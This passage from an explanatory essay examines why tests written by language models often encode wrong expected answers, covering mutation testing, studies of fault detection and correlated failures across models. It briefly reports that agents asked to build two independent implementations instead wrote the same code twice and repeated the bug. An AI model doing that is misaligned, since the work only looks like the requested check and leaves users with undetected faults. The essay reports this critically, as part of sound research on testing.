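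A test may fail on the old code because of a timeout or a missing file, so somebody has to check the reason. A bigger problem is that tests with wrong answers fail on the old code too. If the firm's old program charged no late fees, then `late_fee(30) == 25` fails on the old program and passes on the new one, just as a correct test would. This is probably the usual case. In 99.8% of the comparable cases that Charoosaei and colleagues examined, the faulty behaviour that a test required hadn't existed before the change. Nearly all of those tests would presumably have failed on the old code and passed on the new.

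The vendor's agents never recorded a restored bug as correct, even when they wrote tests against the broken version. They worked from a written statement of the expected behaviour, which they couldn't edit, and were told to report any conflict between it and the product. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two requirements and one model. Relying on a written statement also moves the risk to that statement. One detailed specification told the agents to check an output meant for other programs, but the bug affected only the output meant for people, so four separate sessions followed the specification and missed the bug.

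### Mutation testing and faults in model-written code

Mutation testing automates Seemann's sabotage by planting many small faults. It is good at exposing tests that can't fail, but it treats the current code as correct. In the faulty `late_fee`, one planted change would replace `< 30` with `<= 30` and fix the bug. The test for day 30 would then fail, and the tool would count the fix as a fault that the suite had caught.

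High mutation scores therefore don't show that the expected answers are right. This applies both to the scores above 90% that Al-Ahmad and colleagues reported for model-written suites and to the 88.3% that human-written suites reached on the classes where they ran.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well such scores work on mistakes that models actually make. The researchers collected 233,300 programs that five models had written for Python exercises, half of them from deliberately flawed descriptions. Of these programs, 73,785 gave wrong outputs. Models then wrote tests for a selection of the faulty programs. From these tests, the researchers drew random suites that matched the full collection in statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

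On average, the suites ran an input that exposed the fault in 32% to 39% of the programs, depending on the criterion used to choose the suites. But they detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, mainly because the expected answers in the tests were wrong. Choosing suites by mutation score was barely better than choosing them by coverage.

The researchers then hid the code and had the models write new answers for the revealing inputs from the description alone. The highest detection rate was 28.6%, up from 1%, for GPT-5-mini on one collection of exercises. Averaged over all the models and collections, the rate rose from about 2% to about 8% for suites chosen for their mutation score, but didn't improve for suites chosen for coverage. Hamidi and colleagues say they expected no improvement there because the inputs had stayed the same, but the inputs had also stayed the same in the suites that improved.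 Without a better explanation, the corrected figures deserve some caution.

The rates are low partly because the researchers kept only hard faults. They discarded every fault that at least a quarter of the available tests exposed, which removed 59% of the faults, and then kept only the hardest remaining one for each task and model, leaving 6,066. A typical bug is much easier to expose, but tests still miss it if their expected output is the wrong output that the bug produces.

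### Separate authors for code and tests

A second model can write the tests from the request without seeing the code. This prevents it from copying the code, and the results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that even a new session of the same model helps. But it can't remove a misreading of the request that both models share.

None of these studies measured how often different models make the same mistake in tests, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured it in programs. They had twelve models solve 224 problems and compared which test cases each program failed. Programs by different models failed the same test cases far more often than expected by chance. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures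 were independent. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Nogueira and colleagues, programs that people wrote independently also often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers interpreted an ambiguous specification the same way. The 224 problems came from programming contests and had precise statements, so models may share even more misreadings of ordinary requests.

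Separate authors also have to work independently. In the Zstd experiment, one version of the prompt asked agents to compare independent implementations, but no agent built two complete ones. Where a comparison might have exposed a bug, they usually wrote the same code twice and repeated the bug.

Given the instruction "charge 25 after 30 days", the model that writes the code and a second model that writes the tests may both start the fee on day 30, and every test will pass. If only one of them does, a test will fail, but the failure doesn't show which model is right. Someone who knows the firm's rule still has to say whether the fee starts on day 30.
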